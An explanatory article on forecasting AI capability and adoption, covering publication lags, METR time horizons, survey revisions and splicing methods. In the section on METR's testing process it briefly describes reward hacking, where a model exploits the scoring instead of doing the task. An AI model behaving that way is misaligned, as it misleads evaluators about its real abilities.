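# Forecasting AI capability and adoption from the data available when decisions are made

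## What a forecaster knows on the day of a decision

Forecasting AI capability and adoption means estimating how capable AI systems are, or how many people and firms use them, for a time that no published figure yet covers. Governments, companies and AI laboratories need such estimates because their decisions rarely coincide with the release of new data. A statistics office may take half a year to collect, check and release a survey. A group that tests AI models may need weeks for a single model, and may skip some models altogether. Much of the vocabulary comes from economics, where forecasters have long had to estimate how fast an economy is growing before the official number comes out.

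### One budget and its dates

On 6 October 2026 the Irish government presented its budget for the following year. Kitson (2026), in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*, listed among its measures money for the Local Enterprise Offices, which support micro and small businesses, and for a new AI Office to promote AI literacy. How much help of this kind firms need depends partly on how many already use AI and how many would take it up unaided. Suppose, then, that a ministry in this position wants to know what share of EU firms will be using AI in 2027, as a yardstick for firms at home. (Only the dates come from the Irish case; the ministry's question is an illustration.)

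The usual source is a yearly survey that national statistics offices carry out and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compiles. The share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The 20.0% was the latest EU figure on budget day, but it was based on answers collected months earlier. Eurostat (2025) notes that the fieldwork usually takes place in the first half of the year and the results are released in December or the following January.

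A forecast involves a reference period and three dates. The reference period is the time a figure describes. The publication date is the day the figure is released, and the publication lag is the gap between the end of the reference period and that day. The decision date is the day someone must act. The outcome date is the day the figure being forecast is published.

| When | What happens | Place in the forecast |
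|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Firms answer the 2025 survey | Reference period of the latest known figure |
| 11 December 2025 | Eurostat publishes 20.0% | Publication date of that figure |
| First half of 2026 | Firms answer the 2026 survey | Reference period of the missing "present" figure |
| 6 October 2026 | The government presents its budget | Decision date |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Eurostat is due to publish the 2026 figure | Too late for budget day |
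| First half of 2027 | Firms answer the 2027 survey while the ministry spends the money | Reference period of the outcome |
| December 2027 or January 2028 | Eurostat is due to publish the 2027 figure | Outcome date |

The ministry cannot just wait for Eurostat's figures. The EU regulation summarized in the European Parliament's *Economic governance* (2013) requires euro-area governments to submit draft budget plans by 15 October and adopt their budgets by 31 December. If Eurostat releases its figures on 11 December, as it did in 2025, they will arrive nearly two months after the first deadline and about three weeks before the second, which might still leave time for an amendment. Canada's government was better placed. According to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), it presented its budget on 5 November 2026 and could cite a figure for the same year, when 19.2% of firms were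 using AI, up from 6.1% in 2024.

The table also shows why the forecast distance, or how far ahead a forecast looks, can mislead. The starting figure, the latest known value from which the forecaster projects forward, describes a time two years before the outcome, so the forecaster has to estimate two years of change. About three quarters of that time had already passed by budget day, so the forecast distance from budget day to the middle of the outcome's reference period is only about six months.

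### The information set

Everything published or otherwise available to the forecaster on the decision date makes up the information set. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, write it as Ωᵥ, where v marks a particular moment in the flow of data releases. If the forecaster follows N series, and the last observation of series n available at that moment is for time Tₙ(v), then, leaving aside that some series are monthly and others yearly,

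Ωᵥ = { yₙ(t) : t ≤ Tₙ(v), n = 1, …, N }.

The end points Tₙ(v) differ from series to series, which economists call a "ragged edge". On 6 October 2026, the EU adoption series ended in the first half of 2025. As of September, the latest entry in the update list of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how AI models handle long tasks, was dated 8 May 2026. The research group Epoch AI was using capability scores as they stood on 1 September. A forecaster who called all these numbers "current" would be mixing three different dates.

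A figure enters the forecaster's information set when it is published, whatever period it describes. By October 2026, firms would normally have answered that year's survey, but national offices had until the end of the quarter to send the results to Eurostat. The EU figure had not been published, so it was still outside the set. If a national office releases its own country's result early, that number is in the set. The set contains each series as it stood on the decision date, before later revisions, and this version is called a vintage. Bańbura and colleagues point out that two successive vintages can differ because statisticians have released new figures or revised old ones.

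With the set defined, the forecast itself is short to write down. If y(2027) is the share of EU firms using AI in the 2027 survey, the forecast is

E[ y(2027) | Ωᵥ ],

the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given what the forecaster knows on the decision date. Two people with the same Ωᵥ can still disagree, since the probabilities depend on how each of them thinks adoption spreads. Neither may use anything outside Ωᵥ. This sounds too obvious to need a formula, but it is easy to break when someone tests a method years later with the finished data in front of them.

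The same expression splits into two parts:

E[ y(2027) | Ωᵥ ] = E[ y(2026) | Ωᵥ ] + E[ y(2027) − y(2026) | Ωᵥ ].

A forecast is the sum of a nowcast, which estimates a present value whose official figure is not yet published, and the expected change from there. Any error in the nowcast carries over in full to the forecast unless an error in the expected change offsets it, so a forecaster who neglects the nowcast usually neglects the part where better data would help most. Experience with gross domestic product (GDP) suggests the same. In the literature that Bańbura and colleagues surveyed, GDP forecasts substantially beat the naive assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, especially for the current quarter. AI adoption has a much shorter record than GDP and could be easier or harder to predict.

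### What the figures measure

Capability figures come in three main forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Scores can't exceed 100%, so once the frontier models (the best, or among the best, at the time) all score close to that limit, the benchmark is of little use for comparing them or measuring further progress.

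The task time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, 50% or 80%. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

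The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks so that models from different years can be compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024, frontier scores have risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year.

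The adoption rate is the share of a stated population that reports using AI, and it depends heavily on which population is chosen. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, according to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks about their present and planned AI use. About 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The last figure is much higher than the share of firms using AI mainly because large firms employ most people and adopt AI most readily.

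All three can be right, but a forecaster who combines a starting figure from one with a growth rate from another will get a meaningless result. The Irish example has a less obvious version of this problem. Eurostat's survey covers firms with ten or more people, and smaller ones only where a country opts in, but the Local Enterprise Offices also serve firms below that size. Even a perfect forecast of the EU figure would not cover some of the businesses the ministry means to help.

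Companies supply the figures for users and revenue. A user count is the number of people who used a service within a stated window, usually a week or a month, and a monthly count is always at least as large as a weekly one for the same service. Annualized revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so a company that takes in $100 million in a month reports $1.2 billion. This figure shows the current pace of sales rather than the past year's revenue, and the company will earn that much over the next year only if the pace holds.

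The error that a delay introduces depends on how the measured quantity grows. Adoption rates and benchmark scores are percentages, so although they can rise quickly in the middle of their range, an old figure cannot be too low by more than its distance from 100. The ECI has no such ceiling, but as long as it rises linearly, the error is modest and easy to compute. At 14 points a year, a six-month-old figure is 7 points too low. That is slightly more than the full width of the 90% interval (159.3 to 165.8) that Epoch AI gives for Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in its September data.

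Task time horizons and annualized revenue can keep doubling. If a quantity doubles every D months and the latest figure is L months old, the present value is 2^(L/D) times that figure. With a doubling time of six months, a nine-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.8, and the absolute gap grows each month the figure isn't updated. METR fits an exponential trend to time horizons because it has found no sign of a slowdown that would justify another curve. The trend can continue beyond what the tasks can measure, however, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. User counts can double for years while a service is small, but a service with a billion users can double at most three times before it runs out of people.

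Some of this difference comes from the choice of scale. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a steadily rising index and an exponentially growing horizon can describe the same models without contradiction.

### Four sources of error

The ministry's forecast can go wrong in four ways, and the EU figures can illustrate each one. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), a news report on the December release, gives the share of firms using AI as 7.7% for 2021, 8.1% for 2023, 13.5% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. The simplest projection repeats the latest yearly rise of 6.5 points, giving 26.5% for 2026 and 33% for 2027.

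An old starting figure distorts a forecast when the forecaster forgets its age. Someone who reads "20%" in the autumn of 2026, takes it for the present level and adds one year's growth of 6.5 points will forecast 26.5% for 2027. That is 6.5 points lower than the same growth rate would give if the forecaster had added the missing year of growth.

A later revision is different because the forecaster made no mistake with the data available. Suppose that statisticians later revise the 2025 figure from 20% to 19% and leave 2024 unchanged. The starting level falls by one point, and the latest yearly rise falls from 6.5 points to 5.5. The projection adds that rise twice, so the forecast for 2027 drops by three points, from 33% to 30%.

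The forecaster also has to choose a growth rate. The average rise from 2021 to 2025 was about 3 points a year, less than half the latest annual rise, and projecting at that pace gives about 26% for 2027. The data don't show which past period is the right guide. A rate can also be correct for years and then change, as the ECI's did. Epoch AI estimates that progress was 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

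The last error is choosing the wrong curve. Instead of adding 6.5 points each year, a forecaster could note that the share grew by 48% between 2024 and 2025 and assume it keeps growing at that rate. That gives nearly 30% for 2026 and 44% for 2027. Both curves pass exactly through the last two data points, but their forecasts for 2027 differ by 11 points. The 48% growth rate cannot continue through 2030, because more than 100% of firms would then be using AI, but it could still hold through 2027.

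These errors can also cancel. A forecaster who starts from too low a figure and assumes growth that is too fast may still get the right number, so one such success is little evidence that the method works. The usual way to score a method over many forecasts is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is in the same units as the figure being forecast and gives large misses extra weight. Three forecasts that miss by 1, 1 and 7 points have an average miss of 3 points but a root mean square error of about 4.1.

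## How late each measurement arrives

To correct for an old starting figure, a forecaster needs to know how old it is, and the publication date is a poor guide to its age. By the time an independent score for an AI model appears, the developer has finished training it, the developer's staff have usually worked with it for a while, customers have often got access to it, and an outside group has tested it. Surveys of firms and workers go through fewer steps before publication, but their delays still range from weeks to most of a year.

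### From finished model to published score

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. METR had tested an early version in March, so a working model existed by then. METR added a time horizon for that early version to its public list on 8 May, a month after the announcement and five to ten weeks after the test. A panel of experts was already making its forecasts when the figure came out.

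Anthropic's own test results let outsiders estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR measured it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, starts from the roughly 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and converts Mythos Preview's jump on the capabilities index into about 2.86 doublings. That gives 12 × 2^2.86, or 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks. METR's later measurement could not confirm or rule out this estimate, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

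Much of METR's delay comes from the routine work of testing a model, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model they have to set up access controls, and for an open-source one they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, since many of the tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Next they launch the main test, with six attempts at each task and about a thousand in all. This would take a day if everything worked, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to restart runs. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore the affected attempts.

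The gap between a model's release and the publication of METR's measurement varies widely. METR took 15 days to list Claude Opus 4.6 and 77 days to list Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and METR added it on 3 February 2026. METR added GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, in the month of its release, so METR must have started work before the public had the model.

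Some models never get a published time horizon. METR publishes one once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, but its capacity is limited and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. On 2 September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon, and METR had added nothing since Mythos Preview in May. A plot of the best published horizon by date would have been flat for almost four months. The models that might have raised it were missing from the data, so the flat stretch was not evidence that progress had paused.

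### Progress inside the developer

A developer may also hold back a finished model. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks' work inside Anthropic, where METR's staff had seen scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had not released three recent models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Model 2 had therefore existed for at least three months without appearing in any public product. Anthropic's staff were already using the most capable internal model in their own research.

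METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Leaving out the newest unreleased models lowers the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document that accompanied Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models not yet launched. The difference is small, and the confidence interval contains both figures. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the Substack thezvi, noted that the public models alone could also mean that Anthropic made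 a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz argued that the internal models rule this out. A handful of extra models is weak evidence for any trend, but these fall in exactly the months where the two readings differ.

A faster pace and a one-time jump lead to different forecasts. Suppose that between October 2025 and October 2026, public models improved as much as they would have in 1.7 years at the old pace. If the pace has risen to 1.7 times the old one, the total by October 2027 will be 3.4 years' worth of progress. If there was one jump worth 0.7 years and the old pace then resumed, the total will be 2.7. In the autumn of 2026, someone who could see only released models had little basis for preferring either number.

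METR's finding is also about only one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an acceleration of 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices of analysis. To explain the gap between Anthropic and the rest, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could make progress look faster than it is, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

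Tracking training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, would not have helped an outsider catch the change sooner, because METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Staff opinion is quick to collect, but it is poor evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

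Some of the evidence may never reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying this information could help other developers move faster. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most research happens inside the frontier laboratories, so policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of how quickly progress is speeding up.

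Official risk reports also arrive late. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered its models as of 15 July. METR, which also had access to a private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the report described. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government that relied on the August report had to wait until November for this correction, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

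Recognizing a change in the pace of progress generally takes longer than publishing a single score, because it requires scores from several models before and after the change. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration in its index to April 2024, using data through Gemini 3 Pro, which was released 19 months later.

### Surveys of firms and workers

BTOS is quick by the standards of official statistics. The Census Bureau publishes new estimates every two weeks, within weeks of receiving the answers. According to Allen, the bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million US businesses into six groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each group is surveyed every 12 weeks. A firm receives four or five questionnaires before the bureau draws a new sample the following year. The AI question covers the previous two weeks. Since November 2025 it has covered AI use in any business function,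 rather than only in producing goods or services.

The price of this speed is noise. The last four surveys of 2025 brought in about 20,000 responses each, roughly a tenth of the firms in a group. If they were a simple random sample, an adoption rate of 18% would have a standard error of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27 percentage points. The real error is probably larger, since the firms that reply may differ from those that don't. Adoption had been rising by 3.9 points a year, which is 0.15 points every two weeks, so two successive surveys cannot reliably show whether it has moved. Allen therefore averages four surveys at a time, which also evens out differences between the groups of firms. But the midpoint of such an average lies three weeks before the latest survey. The smoothing makes the figure more reliable and three weeks older.

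More detailed questions take longer to process. The Census Bureau ran a supplement to BTOS, with a longer set of questions on AI, from November 2025 to January 2026. It published the results in the spring, when the first answers were at least about four months old. Results from a June 2025 household survey came out in April 2026, at least nine months later.

The Real-Time Population Survey has asked individuals about generative AI once a quarter since August 2024, usually with 5,000 to 6,000 responses. When the Federal Reserve published Allen's comparison of US surveys on 3 April 2026, the survey's latest round in the comparison was from November 2025, more than four months earlier. Even figures that are published quickly can be old by the time people use them, because analysts need time to compare them with others and readers keep quoting the comparison.

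The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty among business executives every month, and a monthly report covered AI before the end of 2025. But as of Allen's note, the bank had asked the AI questions only once, in November, of 1,032 respondents. A single round gives a level but no growth rate, and the figure becomes more out of date each month until the bank repeats the questions.

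Companies decide when to announce user counts. A company has an incentive to announce a round number as soon as it passes one, and can stay silent if growth stalls. The lag therefore has no fixed length, and the missing figures are probably less flattering than the published ones. Revenue figures arrive more regularly from companies listed on a stock exchange, which publish accounts on a schedule. For a private AI developer, the public often has only an annualized revenue figure from an announcement or a press report, and has to work out which month it was based on.

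The table compares these sources by lag. For a survey, the lag is the time from when people answer to when the results are published. For METR's time horizons, it is the time from a model's release or announcement to when METR publishes the model's time horizon.

| Source | Unit | Frequency | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | One AI model | Irregular | 15 days (Claude Opus 4.6), 31 days (Mythos Preview), 77 days (Gemini 3 Pro); some models never |
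| BTOS | Firms | Every two weeks | Weeks |
| BTOS supplement on AI | Firms | Occasional | About two to six months |
| Eurostat survey | EU firms with ten or more people | Yearly | About six months |
| Household survey of June 2025 | People in households | One round considered here | At least nine months |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Quarterly | More than four months for the latest round in Allen's note |
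| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | AI questions once, by April 2026 | Less than two months |
| Company user counts | Users in a week or month | When the company chooses | No fixed lag |
| Company revenue | Money | Quarterly if listed, otherwise irregular | Weeks, or no fixed lag |

### Three adoption rates for late 2025

Allen's three US figures all describe November or December 2025, so lag cannot explain why they are so far apart. The figures are 18% of firms using AI (BTOS), 41% of workers using it (Real-Time Population Survey), and 78% of the labor force working for employers that use it (Survey of Business Uncertainty).

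Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. In BTOS, a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but provide 27% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and provide 56%. The Survey of Business Uncertainty weights firms by employment, so if one department of the firm with 30,000 employees uses AI, all 30,000 count toward the 78%. A survey of individuals would count only those who use AI themselves.

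A little arithmetic shows how far firm size can take the explanation. Suppose that every US firm with 50 or more employees used AI. These are 5% of all firms, so for the overall share to be 18%, about 14% of the smaller firms would have to use it too. Weighting by employment then gives

0.27 × 14% + 0.73 × 100% ≈ 77%.

Even this extreme case falls just short of the executive survey's 78%, if the small firms that use AI are of average size for their group. Some large firms have surely not adopted AI, so something besides firm size must be raising one figure or lowering the other.

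The survey questions are a likely cause. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Counting only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, lowers the share of the labor force from 78% to 54%, much closer to the 41% of workers who use generative AI. The Census Bureau, by contrast, designed its original question to count only significant use, and Allen suggests that firms may still read the newer one that way. About 10% or 11% of BTOS respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives should know more, but they may feel pressure to present their firms as up to date. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these effects contributes.

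Even within one survey, estimates of adoption also depend on how much use is required. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work at all, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. A forecaster interested in AI's effect on daily work might reasonably start from 12%. Allen recommends BTOS for measuring the spread of AI across businesses, and treats the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.

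### Turning lag into error

If a quantity doubles every D months, a figure L months old is too low by a factor of 2^(L/D). Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Tenfold growth is 3.32 doublings, so revenue doubles every 12/3.32 = 3.6 months, and a figure two months old is too low by a factor of 2^(2/3.6) = 1.47. If that figure were $10 billion, current revenue would be nearly $15 billion.

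The same delay causes a larger error as growth speeds up. According to Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in early 2026. At those rates, current revenue would be 21%, 29% and 41% higher, respectively, than a two-month-old figure. A rule of thumb from 2024, such as adding a fifth to the latest figure in the press, would have covered only about half the gap by 2026.

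Using its newer set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. If that trend held, the frontier time horizon grew by a factor of 1.18 in the 31 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and METR's figure, and by 1.50 during the 77-day delay for Gemini 3 Pro. The growth factors for successive delays multiply, so one month between training and release followed by two months until publication gives 1.17 × 1.38, or about 1.62.

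The formula also gives the greatest age at which a figure is still good enough. If the present value may exceed the published one by at most a fraction e, then

L = D × log₂(1 + e).

For a tolerance of 10% and a doubling time of 131 days, the maximum age of a measurement, L, is 18 days. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 was 15 days old when published, so it stayed within this limit for only three more days.

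Any such correction uses a doubling time that is itself out of date. On 2 September 2026 the newest model on METR's list was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 148 days earlier. A doubling time of 131 days gives a correction of 2^(148/131), or 2.19. If progress has become s times as fast, and the doubling time of the horizon has shortened in the same proportion, the correction should be 2.19^s. METR's acceleration of 1.4 for all developers would raise it to 3.0, and its 1.9 for Anthropic would raise it to 4.4. A faster rise in the index may not shorten the doubling time in the same proportion, but 2.19 is fairly clearly too low. A forecaster in September could not have used either acceleration figure, because METR published them in November.

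Delays matter less for adoption rates than for time horizons. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, on the older BTOS question. At that pace, the 18% for December was about one point too low when Allen's note appeared three months later. The share of workers using generative AI had risen by 9.7 points in a year, and at that rate its November figure was about 3.5 points too low by the same date. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by about 60% in three months.

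Adoption by firms rose 3.9 points, a proportional increase of 68%, which is equivalent to doubling in about 16 months. But for a forecaster who works in percentage points, using the wrong survey is a bigger risk than using an old one. If a ministry waited two weeks for the next BTOS release, its figure would include about 0.15 points more growth, whereas mistaking the share of workers for the share of firms would make its starting figure 23 points too high.

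## How published figures change afterwards

An information set's figures for past periods can change after the decision date. AI measures change in this way mainly because researchers re-estimate old results with a better test, survey offices reword their questions, or models improve until a test can no longer measure them. A forecast can change much more than the figure it is based on. When METR re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026, the best model's score rose by 11%, but a one-year projection from it rose by about two thirds.

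### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR published its first set of time horizons, Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025 and released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or repaired had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. The number of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

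METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimates changed, some by a large amount, even though the models were the same.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), 50% horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
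| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 projected one year ahead | 22 hours | 37 hours |

The last row applies the doubling formula to Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon at the time, over 365 days:

289 × 2^(365/165) ≈ 1,340 minutes, or 22 hours

320 × 2^(365/131) ≈ 2,210 minutes, or 37 hours.

Most of the gap between the two projections comes from the change in doubling time. The old starting figure with the new doubling time gives 33 hours, while the new starting figure with the old doubling time gives 25. The gap widens further into the future, and after two years the projections are 103 and 254 hours. METR describes progress under the new version as 20% more rapid, but that is roughly the percentage cut in the doubling time, and the number of doublings per year rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

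The doubling time fell because estimates for older models went down and estimates for recent ones went up, which made the line through them steeper. The doubling time for the longer trend since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-running them. A forecaster using that trend would have raised the one-year projection only from about 17.5 hours to 19.

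The new software explains little of this. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the shift is more surprising than that suggests, because the interval allows for an entirely fresh set of tasks and METR kept most of the old ones.

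*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast that Cotra published on 14 January, fifteen days before METR released version 1.1. The long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Version 1.1's figure of 37 hours would have been near the top of that range. By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

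METR soon revised version 1.1 too. On 3 March 2026, eleven days after listing Claude Opus 4.6, it removed a penalty term from its statistical model that had made the fitted curve of success against task length too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that the change cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) from METR's data as of October 2026, almost back to the original version's 289 minutes.

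*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside study, also re-estimated the horizons. It used the same 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but did not assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, it found that longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Both of METR's estimates for GPT-4 fall in this range. If a four-minute task and a nine-minute task are about equally hard for AI, changing a few tasks can move a model's horizon a long way, which may help explain the 57% drop.

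Some errors change the level but not the trend. If every human completion time were twice the true value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. It also kept METR's choice of tasks, which had moved the trend in January.

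### A new question in the BTOS

In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its BTOS question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Allen reports that adoption as measured by the old question grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. The 18% figure for December came from the new question. A forecaster who treated these figures as one continuous series would conclude that adoption had almost doubled in three months. At that pace, more than half of US firms would be using AI by the end of 2026.

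At the old pace, adoption would have risen by about one point between September and December, to 10.6%. The other 7.4 points are a rough estimate of what the new wording added. To compare 2024 with 2026, a forecaster has to splice the series, which means adjusting one so that it joins the other. There are two simple ways to do it:

- **Add the difference.** Raising every old figure by 7.4 points gives 13.1% for September 2024. Annual growth stays at 3.9 points, and the projection for December 2026 is about 22%.
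- **Multiply by the ratio.** The new figure is 1.7 times the old one, so September 2024 becomes 9.7%. Annual growth rises to 6.6 points, and the projection for December 2026 is nearly 25%.

Adding a fixed difference assumes that the firms using AI only outside production were a constant share of all firms, while multiplying by a fixed ratio assumes that their share grew in proportion to that of other AI users. Proportional growth seems more likely over time, since office uses of AI were surely spreading as well, but the differences between industries favor adding. In professional services, the reported share rose by 10.6 points at the break, or 47%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, from about 4.7% to 12.2%. Applying the professional services ratio to manufacturing would give 6.9%, and applying the difference would give 15.3%, which is also wrong but closer to the reported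 12.2%.

A single adjustment for the whole economy can therefore be badly wrong for part of it. It can also be badly wrong for firms of a particular size. On the old question, firms with fewer than 50 employees reported about as much AI use as those with 50 to 249. The first results from the new question showed a stronger link between size and adoption.

A better method is to ask both versions of the question for a while. If the bureau put each wording to a random half of its roughly 20,000 respondents, one survey would measure the effect of the wording to within about one percentage point, assuming simple random sampling. Failing that, a forecaster can keep the two series separate, as Allen does, and take growth from the old one and the latest level from the new one. Measuring growth in the new series means waiting, because until November 2026 it was less than a year old and could not show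 a year's growth.

### When models outgrow the test

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artifact.

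METR's success curve shows why the upper end is hard to estimate precisely. In its simplest form, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). Suppose a suite has ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. A model with a 60-hour horizon should complete 60/90 of them, or about seven, and a model with a 120-hour horizon should complete 120/150, or eight. Doubling the horizon adds little more than one expected success, and chance can easily produce or hide a difference that small.

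METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Researchers had estimated the length of the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank near the top. METR's rough correction for these errors lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

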